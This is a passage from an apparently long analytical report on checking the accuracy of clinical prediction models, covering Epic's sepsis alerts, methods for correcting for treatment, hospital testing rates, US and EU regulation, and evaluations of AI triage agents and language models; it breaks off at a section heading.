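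None of this explains version 1's poor result at Michigan. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) report in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the alerts were live on two hospital units. Most patients in the study therefore cannot have been treated because of an alert. The model also never flagged 1,709 of the patients who developed sepsis, so alerts cannot have affected what happened to them. If the model's true sensitivity had been 60% instead of 33%, its alerts would have had to prevent about 1,700 cases of sepsis, twice as many as occurred among the flagged patients.

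### Correcting for treatment

The proposed correction by Ansari and colleagues estimates how many events the alerts prevented and adds them back. It needs two quantities: how many more patients receive treatment since the alerts began, and how much the treatment lowers a patient's risk. In the example above, 150 more patients receive treatment, and each one's risk falls by 20 percentage points on average, which gives 30 prevented events. Then:

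PPV = (events among flagged patients + prevented events) ÷ flagged patients = (45 + 30) ÷ 150 = 50%

Sensitivity = 1 − missed events ÷ (all events + prevented events) = 1 − 25 ÷ (70 + 30) = 75%

Both figures match the ones from silent mode.

The researchers tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians, who differed in how readily they acted on alerts. When the alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the uncorrected PPV by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values, even when a second new test also led doctors to treat more patients.

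The simulation left out the hardest part of the problem, however. Real doctors treat some patients because of things the record doesn't contain, such as how ill they look, but the simulated clinicians did not. Treated and untreated patients in real hospitals therefore differ in ways nobody has measured, which makes it difficult to estimate how much good the treatment does. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that no one can test whether such hidden differences exist, and they derive how much error these would introduce. In the example, an analyst who thought the treatment lowered risk by 30 points instead of 20 would calculate a PPV of 60% instead of 50%.

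The method also assumes that each patient gets only one prediction and that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. It doesn't yet apply to Epic's models because they produce a new score every 15 minutes.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022) proposes instead to check the model only on patients who received standard care and no extra treatment. The paper's example is TREWS, the sepsis system tested at five hospitals, which estimates the risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Because doctors treat the sickest patients first, the remaining patients are not typical, so the method examines accuracy among patients with similar characteristics rather than across the whole group. It avoids modelling how doctors choose whom to treat, but it too depends on assumptions about what the record leaves out. Ansari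 and colleagues add that procedures of this type can show that a model's performance has changed but not by how much.

### Ways to check a model, and what they cost

A hospital can avoid most of these difficulties by testing the model in silent mode before staff see any alerts. According to Veeva's trial registration, *realtime streaming clinical use engine for medical escalation*, one team ran a deterioration model silently on two wards from February 2019 and tracked its accuracy on a live web dashboard. Live comparison was therefore technically possible while Michigan was still collecting its data.

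The dashboard showed an AUROC of 0.77, down from 0.85 in the historical records. Sensitivity and specificity had also fallen, but PPV had risen from 12% to 30%, so a hospital that followed PPV alone would have thought the model had improved. The figures imply that about 15% of cases on the two wards ended in deterioration, compared with 4% in the historical records, and a higher rate raises PPV even when a model gets worse at ranking patients. The team described the overall comparison as very favorable, which suggests that a hospital should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results.

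The main drawback of silent mode is that, if the alert works, patients go without its benefit during the test. The number of alerts in silent mode may also differ from the number staff will later receive. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* explains that treatment after a first alert changes the patient's later measurements, which determine whether the model raises another. A silent test also ends when the alerts go live, so it can't detect a later decline in the model's performance.

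Physicians can keep checking a live model by reading the charts of a random sample of patients, including those the model did not flag. This is the only method described here that could find sepsis that nobody treated. At Michigan, about 5.4% of unflagged stays involved sepsis, so a random sample of 200 of them would contain about 11 missed cases. Scaling that sample up to the whole hospital and combining it with the known number of flagged cases would put the model's sensitivity between 24% and 54%. That range is wide, but it would have shown that the model was missing at least 46% of septic patients. At 15 minutes per chart, the review would take a physician 50 hours. The review doesn't remove the effect of treatment, since a chart can't show what would have happened without the alert.

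Hiding some alerts at random, as MetroHealth did in its trial, removes it. Routine monitoring would need a smaller share than MetroHealth's half. If Michigan had hidden the alerts of a randomly chosen tenth of its patients, that group would have included 100 septic patients after about four months.

Ansari and colleagues object that once staff rely on an alert, hiding it may put patients at risk or deprive them of a fair share of attention. This objection is strong for an alert that has been shown to help, but much weaker for a new one, because nobody yet knows whether patients are better off with the alert shown or hidden. The best time to hide alerts at random is therefore the first months of use.

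A control chart takes fewer resources. It plots a measure such as the weekly AUROC and marks the range within which chance alone would usually keep it. A cumulative version adds up small deviations, so a slow decline eventually triggers a signal. Factories developed these charts for uniform products and closely controlled data, as *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* points out, but hospital data are neither. With 56 sepsis cases a week, Michigan's weekly AUROC would have varied by about 0.08 in either direction through chance alone. The number of alerts per day is a cruder measure, but it needs no labels and can reveal a change the same day.

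Control charts detect change, so they would not have revealed the main problem with version 1, which performed poorly from its first day and would have produced a steady line. To see the problem, a hospital would have had to mark 0.76, the lowest accuracy that Epic reported, on the chart and notice that the results never reached it.

Practical guidance on these problems is limited. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, counts more than 100 published models for sepsis alone and calls for more research and guidance on how hospitals should monitor such tools. Jenkins and colleagues favor testing a model on each new patient once the outcome is known, which they say would require a continuous supply of data linked to outcomes, computing infrastructure, statistical expertise and steady funding. Someone also has to be responsible for acting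 on the results.

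## Who was supposed to check: vendors, hospitals and regulators

When Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, no American rule clearly required anyone to test it on new patients and publish the result. Epic gave its customers figures from three sites. Hospitals could test the model on their own records or switch it on without testing it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but whether a sepsis alert counted as one was open to legal dispute. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern in clinical AI, in which vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, hospitals point to the vendor's certifications, and clinicians sign the orders. According to the paper, monitoring after installation is rarely funded and even more rarely compulsory.

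### What Epic knew and what it paid for

Epic was in the best position to discover the problem. It had the formula, the training data and a business relationship with every hospital that used the model. A single hospital with poor results could not easily tell whether the model or its own settings were at fault, but Epic could have compared results from twenty customers. The analysis need not have taken long, since Wong and colleagues later did one for four health systems in four weeks.

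Employees of several major health systems that were Epic customers told Casey Ross of the news site STAT that Epic's sepsis model routinely failed to identify sepsis in advance and often raised false alarms. STAT published his investigation in July 2021, and Becker's Hospital Review summarized it in *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Other hospitals told STAT that patients had benefited after staff spent at least a year refining the model.

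STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, through an "honor roll" program it started in 2017. Hospitals that began using the algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Glenn Cohen, a health law scholar at Harvard, objected that Epic had not published its criteria for the awards, and that high adoption is less impressive if the company pays for it.

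Epic replied that the program was voluntary and that it did not charge for the sepsis model. Members had to use a model to predict sepsis early, but it could come from another vendor or the hospital's own staff.

That reply answers the accusation that Epic paid hospitals specifically to use its own model, but hospitals still had a financial reason to choose it. A hospital that wanted the money needed a sepsis model, and Epic's was free and already built into the record system, while any other would have required money or staff time. As Becker's describes the terms, a hospital qualified by installing a model, whether or not the model worked there. If a test showed that Epic's model performed badly, the hospital would have to find a replacement or risk losing the payment. Paying the same sum for a local test would have given hospitals a reason to check the model.

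Epic also told Becker's that sepsis mortality had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health after it began using the model, and that Yale had found a 7% drop in sepsis deaths. Both claims are about outcomes rather than accuracy, but a fall in deaths after a hospital starts using an alert can have other causes.

Epic had no general duty to show its evidence to outsiders. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the Michigan study, argued in a Twitter post quoted by Healthcare Innovation that Epic's models deserved more scrutiny than most because the company also runs the "walled-garden app store" through which other developers reach its customers. Contracts can also make independent comparisons harder, as Valan and colleagues found when they tested Sepsis Watch.

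In 2024, two years after it began recommending local retraining, Epic released seismometer, free open-source software that hospitals can use to measure how well a model performs on their patients. The software makes the calculation easier, but hospital staff still have to decide what counts as sepsis, check the labels and act on a bad result. Hospitals don't have to tell each other what they found.

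### How many hospitals test their models

Hospitals had the patients, outcomes and scores they needed to check the model. At a hospital of Michigan's size, about two weeks of admissions would have been enough. The Michigan researchers blamed the model's spread partly on how easily hospitals could add it to their record systems and partly on loose federal regulation. A free alert that comes with existing software prompts fewer questions than a new scanner, which a hospital has to find money and space for.

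The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analyzed the 2023 answers of 2,425 hospitals in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Health Affairs, January 2025). They found that 65% used predictive models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias, meaning more errors for some groups of patients than for others.

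Probably fewer than 39% of these hospitals did no testing at all. In the survey, each hospital reported what share of its models it had evaluated. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that runs the certification program for health record software, analyzed the same survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. It found that in 2023, 63% of hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and another 17% had tested some or a few. For bias, the figures were 44% and 29%. Nong's percentages closely match the "all or most" figures, so they seem to leave out hospitals that had tested only some of their models.

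By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models linked to their record systems. Among the users, 71% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, 57% had done so for bias, and 58% had evaluated or monitored all or most of them after installation. The averages hide large differences:

| Hospitals in 2024 | Use predictive models | Tested all or most for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias | Monitored all or most after installation |
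|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other record vendors | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Critical access hospitals have fewer than 25 beds and are at least 35 miles from the next hospital. Epic is the leading vendor.

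The gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and those in hospital systems grew from 2023 to 2024. The share that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members. Among independent hospitals it went from 44% to 41%, a change that could be due to chance.

Expertise explains much of the difference. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals that build their own models test more often, probably because building and testing need the same skills. Hospitals with higher profit margins also test more. A small hospital that buys a ready-made model may have no statistician, and Nong pointed out that its patients may be very different from those the model was designed for. Small hospitals also see few cases, so collecting enough for even a basic test can take most of a year.

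Models can work as well in small hospitals as in large ones, even if they are tested less there. Version 2 did as well at Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals as at its largest. But an independent hospital that has not tested its model cannot know whether it works well.

Most of the untested models are in hospitals that belong to a system, rather than in small independent ones. Of every 100 American hospitals, about 71 belong to a system. At the rates in the table, about 61 of those use predictive models, and nearly 15 of the 61 have not reported testing all or most of them. Of the 29 independent hospitals, about 11 use such models and 6 have not reported testing most of them. Helping rural hospitals, as many commentators recommend, would therefore leave most of this testing gap in place.

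The rate of useful testing is probably lower than the survey figure. Only about half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and the respondent was typically the chief information officer, who was reporting on the hospital's own diligence. Hospitals did not have to say how they had tested their models, so a full study like Michigan's and a quick look at a vendor's dashboard could both count. A hospital could also truthfully say yes if its health system had run one test somewhere else.

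Using the 2025 survey, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI. They counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, while ONC had left them out, so the figure does not show a decline from 71%. They did not report how many hospitals tested their models, so the 2024 figures on testing remain the most recent.

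### When a sepsis alert is a medical device

The FDA could have demanded evidence before hospitals used version 1 if the software counted as a medical device. In December 2016, Congress narrowed that category through the 21st Century Cures Act, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out. In simplified form:

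1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices or patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, for example from a patient's record.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

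Version 1 arguably met the first three conditions, since it took data from the record and sent its alerts to doctors and nurses. The fourth was harder to meet. Epic says hospital administrators can see the formula, but a nurse with several patients who gets a new score every 15 minutes cannot realistically check how dozens of inputs combined to produce it. Version 2 is even harder to check by hand because it uses many decision trees.

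In 2022 the FDA issued guidance that interpreted the law more strictly. It said that software for time-critical decisions, such as sepsis alerts, failed the third condition regardless of who received the recommendation. But hundreds of hospitals had already been using version 1 for years, and guidance only explains how the agency interprets the law; it doesn't take a product out of use.

The FDA's revised guidance of January 6, 2026 no longer mentions time-critical decisions under the third condition, and lawyers disagree about what that means. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA has expanded how professionals can use software that is not a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency moved the same limit to the fourth condition, reasoning that a professional may not be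 able to review the basis for a recommendation when time is short. Covington concludes that the overall approach has not changed. Covington's reading is more convincing, because software has to meet all four conditions to escape regulation. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulatory compliance, also lists time-critical sepsis alerts among the software that remains a device under the new guidance.

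Covington notes that the FDA still has not explained which decisions are time-critical. An alert prompting a nurse to start sepsis treatment now would surely qualify. A list of patients for a doctor to review on the morning round might not, even if the same formula produced both. A company that wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to describe its model's output as less urgent than hospitals will treat it.

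The revised guidance is also more lenient towards software that offers only one recommendation. Such software used to fail the third condition, but the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against some of these products if only one option is clinically appropriate. DLA Piper (2026) warns that the agency can withdraw this leniency later. The FDA has changed its position quickly before. In January 2025 it rejected a petition against the 2022 guidance and defended positions that it relaxed a year later, according to the National Law Review.

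The FDA has authorized at least one sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis. It did so in April 2024 through its route for new types of device with low to moderate risk. Prenosis had to submit evidence for a stated use, and the FDA publishes a summary of its reasons when it authorizes a device this way. Outside scientists had no comparable information about version 1 in 2018.

But ImmunoScore has an easier task than Epic's alert. It combines blood markers with data from the record, and it is meant for patients whose doctor already suspects an infection and has ordered a blood culture. It can help the doctor judge how serious the case is, but it does not search the hospital for septic patients no one has noticed. Its authorization shows that a company can get a sepsis model through review, but a model like version 1 might still have failed.

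### A disclosure rule that lasted two years

ONC influences vendors differently, through its certification program. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that the program is voluntary for vendors, but that hospitals need certified record software to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments. Almost every hospital has certified software, so few record vendors can do without certification.

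In 2023 ONC used this influence to require disclosure. Its HTI-1 rule required vendors that supplied a predictive tool with their certified software to give users a "model card", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). The card included the tool's purpose, its development data and any external tests. Vendors also had to assess and manage the tool's risks. The card went to the software's users, not the public, and the rule did not require vendors to run new tests. The requirement took effect at the start of 2025, Healthcare Dive reports.

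In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* gives the agency's reasons as a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. It is much narrower than the proposal in most respects, removing 14 of ONC's 60 certification criteria instead of 34. But it still dropped both the disclosure and the risk management requirements for predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

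The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, so the HTI-1 duties are still formally in force in early December. They will have lasted just under two years. A further proposal, HTI-6, could appear before the end of the year, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

ONC presents its rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), as a way to reduce the burden on developers, increase competition and give hospitals more choice. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed the final rule in general terms but was still studying it. Critics of the proposal argued that the burden would not disappear and that hospitals would have to do more checking themselves. ONC answered that customers probably already pay for the removed functions. It expects developers to invest their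 savings rather than lower their prices.

ONC's doubt about the usefulness of model cards is reasonable. Nobody has shown that the cards changed what hospitals bought or how they treated patients, though two years was a short time to show it. The agency also expects functions already well established in the market to survive without a requirement. That is plausible for a feature doctors use every day, but less so for evidence about accuracy, because vendors with poor results would rather not publish them. Buyers in a competitive market could treat a missing card as a warning, since vendors with good results have every reason to publish theirs. But a hospital that already runs its whole record system on one vendor's software is less free to act on that warning.

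Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. A chain with fifty hospitals can probably insist on such a clause, but an independent hospital has less bargaining power and is also less likely to test the model. Developers may also have duties under FDA rules and nondiscrimination law, according to the National Law Review.

### European rules for triage systems

European law starts from a stricter position. Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *SMART* that software can qualify as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and that the maker must then supply clinical evidence and follow the product's performance after sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for triaging emergency patients, and AI used as a medical device or as a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside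 assessment before sale.

A tool that ranks people in an emergency department would fall under that heading. A sepsis alert for ordinary wards is less clearly a triage system, but it could still be high-risk as a medical device. In either case the maker would have to document the system and monitor it after sale. Unlike American law, the Act also requires hospitals to monitor the high-risk systems they use, following the maker's instructions. If those instructions describe no way to measure accuracy, a hospital might comply without learning how many patients the system misses.

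These duties do not yet apply. Legislators had planned to bring the rules for triage systems into force in August 2026 but postponed them that July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new date as December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists by name, such as emergency triage, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

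### What each remedy would have done about version 1

Reformers disagree about which of these gaps to close. Version 1 is a useful test case, because its faults are now fairly well known.

Requiring approval before sale would put the burden of proof on the company that profits from the model, before any patient depends on it. One good study could also save hundreds of hospitals from repeating the same work. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the editorial published with the Michigan study called for a similar step: external validation of proprietary models before hospitals use them widely.

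Approval usually depends on results from only a few places. A study of version 1 at whichever of Wong and colleagues' four health systems had the best results would have supported Epic's claims. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an analysis that found the FDA had authorized most AI devices based on retrospective studies at a single site. Local retraining adds another problem because it gives every hospital a different copy of version 2. The FDA allows manufacturers to describe planned changes in advance, but for a retrained model it would then be approving a method of building models without having seen the model each hospital uses.

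Compulsory disclosure costs much less, and it would have helped with version 1 if it had covered how Epic defined sepsis and decided when it began. A hospital that knew this could have asked whether the model would ever warn a doctor who did not already suspect sepsis. Epic's customers could already read its accuracy figures, so a card that repeated them would only have reassured hospitals.

To address the problem of unchecked vendor figures, Lohachab and colleagues propose a model card with separate fields for the accuracy a developer claims and the accuracy an evaluation has confirmed. In their example, a model that predicts flare-ups of lung disease has a claimed AUROC of 0.78, and the field for confirmed results is marked as pending. For version 1, that field would have been empty for three years. They also record changes to the card on a blockchain so that anyone can check whether it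 has been altered. This protects the record of a claim but doesn't show that the claim is true, and the empty field helps only if buyers take it seriously.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that recurring local validation, in which each hospital repeatedly tests a model on its own patients, should replace external validation. The results for Epic's models support part of that argument. MetroHealth could not learn from external tests at Michigan how version 1 would perform in Cleveland, and a test from 2019 is little guide to a model's accuracy after a pandemic. A hospital that regularly measures its own results learns how well the model works there, with the definition of sepsis and the threshold it has chosen.

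The case for replacing external validation with local testing is weaker. A hospital can test a model locally only after obtaining the software and connecting it to its records, so it would still need other hospitals' results to decide whether to adopt the model. Hospitals also usually keep their local results private. If the hospital where the model performed worst in Lyons and colleagues' study had tested it and switched it off without reporting the result, its own patients would have had fewer false alarms, but other hospitals would not have learned of the problem. Only 41% of independent hospitals that use predictive models report testing most of them even once.

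Local and external validation also overlap. The 2021 study was a local validation for Michigan Medicine, since the hospital tested the model it was using on its own patients. It became an external validation for everyone else when the researchers published it.

Shared testing bodies could help hospitals that lack the staff and cases to test models themselves. In 2023 Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" for health AI in JAMA. Such a laboratory could employ the statisticians that a 20-bed hospital can't, and it could apply one definition of sepsis to every vendor's model. If one had existed in 2019, it could have run version 1, NEWS and Sepsis Watch on the same patients, a comparison that is still missing.

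But a laboratory's patients differ from the hospital's, so its results have the same weakness as any other external test. Pooling data from several small hospitals solves the shortage of cases but doesn't remove the differences between hospitals. If twenty of them each had 100 sepsis cases a year, they would together reach 100 in under three weeks, yet the combined AUROC could hide the model's poor performance at one hospital where it barely worked. If vendors pay the laboratory, it has a reason to please them, and if hospitals pay, those with the least money will again go without.

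Version 1 makes a good case for a more modest requirement, that hospitals which test a model report the result where other hospitals can see it, along with the definition, threshold and patients they used. If ten of Epic's customers had published comparable figures in 2019, buyers would probably have seen then how widely the results varied, which researchers documented years later. Most hospitals that use predictive models say they already test them, so reporting the results would add little work.

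The main obstacle is that a hospital has little to gain by reporting a bad result. Lawyers for a patient who died of sepsis could use the report as evidence that the hospital knew its alert was unreliable, and the hospital would be criticizing the vendor that also runs its records. A reporting scheme would need to protect hospitals from both risks, perhaps by withholding their names while describing their size and patients. Without that protection, hospitals with good results would be the most likely to report, and the published average would overstate the model's performance.

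## What the record implies for triage by AI agents

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, and sometimes deciding that a patient does not need to come in. Emergency nurses do this when patients arrive, and telephone nurses do it before patients leave home. A hospital delegates triage to software when the software's choice takes effect without a clinician's approval.

Epic's sepsis models scored patients who were already in the hospital, and staff could ignore any alert. An AI agent, a program often built on a language model, can work through several steps by itself, such as questioning a patient, choosing a level of urgency and booking an appointment. By late 2026 some health services were using software for all three tasks.

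### Alerts, recommendations and decisions

An alert leaves the decision with a clinician, who may ignore it. Epic's models work this way, and so does AI Consult, a tool used by the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model reads the clinician's notes during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a message that the clinician has to acknowledge but can then disregard.

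A recommendation goes further, because the software proposes an answer that a clinician then approves or changes. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI) led to improved* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that gives emergency nurses such recommendations. Nurses using the tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

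Under full delegation, nobody has to approve the AI's decision. Smart Triage, a system used in English general practice, assesses patients, sets the urgency and books the appointment. *Autonomous AI Triage in the NHS*, by the software company iatroX, reports that 91% of appointments go through without staff involvement and that waiting times fell by 73%, citing an independent evaluation at one practice, The Groves Medical Centre. England's National Health Service (NHS) plans to route patients automatically through its national app by April 2028, according to *NHS Embraces Algorithmic Patient Routing* (Pkhakadze, 2026).

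Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina sites. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That figure measures the nurses' workload, not whether any caller who should have reached a nurse at once had to wait.

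Consumer chatbots fall somewhere between a recommendation and a decision. No clinician checks the advice, but the user chooses whether to follow it.

A clinician's approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears if the clinician has no time to think. A nurse who must approve 200 recommendations in a shift, with a few seconds for each, will change very few of them. A hospital that describes its system as "clinician-approved" should therefore know how often clinicians overrule it.

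RAND's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* notes that AI triage has already begun in parts of the NHS, but little is known about how well it works and for whom. RAND and the University of Oxford are running an evaluation.

### The argument for compulsory follow-up

The history of sepsis alerts supports an argument for caution with four premises:

1. Developers' accuracy figures did not reliably predict how well Epic's models worked at a particular hospital.
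2. When an agent assigns a patient too little urgency, the patient goes home or never comes in, so nobody sees the error at the time.
3. Clinicians treated many of the patients whom the sepsis model missed. An agent that acts alone removes that safeguard.
4. Nobody examines the patients whom an agent turns away, so the hospital loses the data it would need to check the agent.

A hospital should let an AI agent turn patients away only if the hospital follows up those patients, or a random sample of them, and pays for the follow-up from the start.

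The argument for caution would apply even if agents were no worse than nurses, because without follow-up a hospital could not tell an excellent agent from a poor one.

### Whether language models escape the old problem

The evidence on developers' figures is mixed and comes mostly from one company. Epic's Deterioration Index and version 2 of its sepsis model both roughly matched their documentation. A hospital can conclude only that it needs to test a model locally to find out whether the developer's figures hold there.

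A defender of language models might add that they are a different kind of tool. Version 1 of the sepsis model was a fixed formula that relied partly on doctors' own orders, while a language model can read a patient's plain-language description and ask for missing information. Some results are impressive. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* describes a test of OpenAI's o1 model on the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. The model found the right diagnosis in 67% of cases at the first stage, compared with 50% to 55% for doctors with the same information.

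However, a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer tool for health questions, showed that diagnosis and urgency are separate questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it between January 9 and 11, 2026, when it ran on GPT-5 mini in "thinking" mode. They gave it written cases and asked it to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Each case had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether a sentence nudged the tool toward an answer.

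News coverage focused on one result. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%, the tool chose a level that was too low. Those 64 responses came from only two medical scenarios:

| Scenario | Responses | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. If all six scenarios count, the tool underrated the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. The researchers chose the scenarios, and real emergencies come in a different mix, so neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of how often a real user with an emergency gets bad advice.

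In some of the ketoacidosis cases, the tool identified the condition correctly but underestimated its urgency. It noted that the patient was alert and could sip fluids, and advised seeing a doctor within two days.

Small changes to a case could also have large effects. One scenario described a person with suicidal thoughts who had identified a method. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis message in all 16 variants that described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that also contained laboratory results and vital signs. A developer who had tested only the shorter version would have missed this failure.

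### How the test format changes the result

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that the 52% figure depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. They gave the original cases to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only the basic variant of each case, which leaves four emergency descriptions, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis.

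| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

In free text, the models often gave conditional advice, such as checking blood sugar now, seeing someone today and going to the emergency department if the reading is high. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then assigned every free-text answer to one of the four levels, and they scored much of this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Among the free-text answers to the rewritten emergencies, every one that scored too low was assigned to that level.

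Doctors also disagreed about the right answers. An emergency physician who reviewed a sample of responses did not share the original researchers' view that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors in the original study. Sepsis researchers had the same difficulty, because a model's measured accuracy depended on whose definition of sepsis they used.

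The retest does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because OpenAI did not offer it in their region, and their six models are no longer the newest. On all 60 basic cases, the newer models chose an acceptable level 82% of the time with the original wording and format, hardly more than ChatGPT Health's 80%. In that format, though, they sent every ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department.

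The one-letter format may be the more realistic test for a hospital that wants an agent to book appointments. A chatbot can tell a patient to come in today if a reading is high, but a booking system has to choose a particular slot, just as the test makes the model choose one letter. The best test would let the model ask questions and receive scripted answers before it chooses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment in the field.

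Written cases leave out the user, who may forget to mention a symptom or misread the advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) addressed that gap with a randomized study of the general public. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji discusses the study alongside the ChatGPT Health test. He expects the models to improve but thinks human clinicians are still better at real triage.

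Local testing is more necessary for language models than it was for fixed scores. Version 1 of the sepsis model used the same formula for years, so what a hospital learned from testing it once stayed useful. A language model's results change with its instructions. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told GPT-5.3 Instant to reason like a front-line clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs attention, the share of acceptable answers rose from 74% to 90% in a single run. A vendor can change the instructions or the model overnight, and the hospital's last test may then no longer apply to the system in use.

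### Patients who leave take the evidence with them

Michigan's researchers could count the septic patients whom version 1 missed because those patients were in hospital, where staff kept recording their measurements and treatment. Staff make no such record for a patient whom an agent tells to stay at home.

Suppose 10,000 people call a telephone service in a year and 300 of them need same-day care. Two agents each send 4,000 callers to a clinician and tell the other 6,000 to stay home.

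| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent callers sent to a clinician | 270 | 210 |
| Urgent callers told to stay at home | 30 | 90 |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Sensitivity in the service's records, if nobody returns | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity in the service's records, if a third of missed callers return | 96% | 88% |

Agent B misses three times as many urgent callers as agent A, but if no missed callers return, neither service's records show any missed cases. Even when a third of them return, agent B looks almost as good in the records as agent A really is. If the vendor then retrains agent B on these records, the other 60 callers it missed will count as people who were right to stay at home.

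Michigan Public (2026) reports a case from Kenya that could easily have ended this way. Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. She told the reporter that on any other day, "That child would have just gone home." If that had happened, Penda's records would have shown an ordinary visit.

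The loss of data is less severe in some health systems. An insurer that runs its own hospitals, or a national service with linked records, can see whether a patient it turned away reached an emergency department the next day. The operator of an American telephone line may never learn that a caller went to a competitor's hospital. The loss also depends on what the agent decides. If it books a patient for tomorrow instead of today, the doctor who sees the patient can notice the mistake. The most evidence is lost when the agent decides that the patient needs no appointment.

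### What clinicians add, and what they take away

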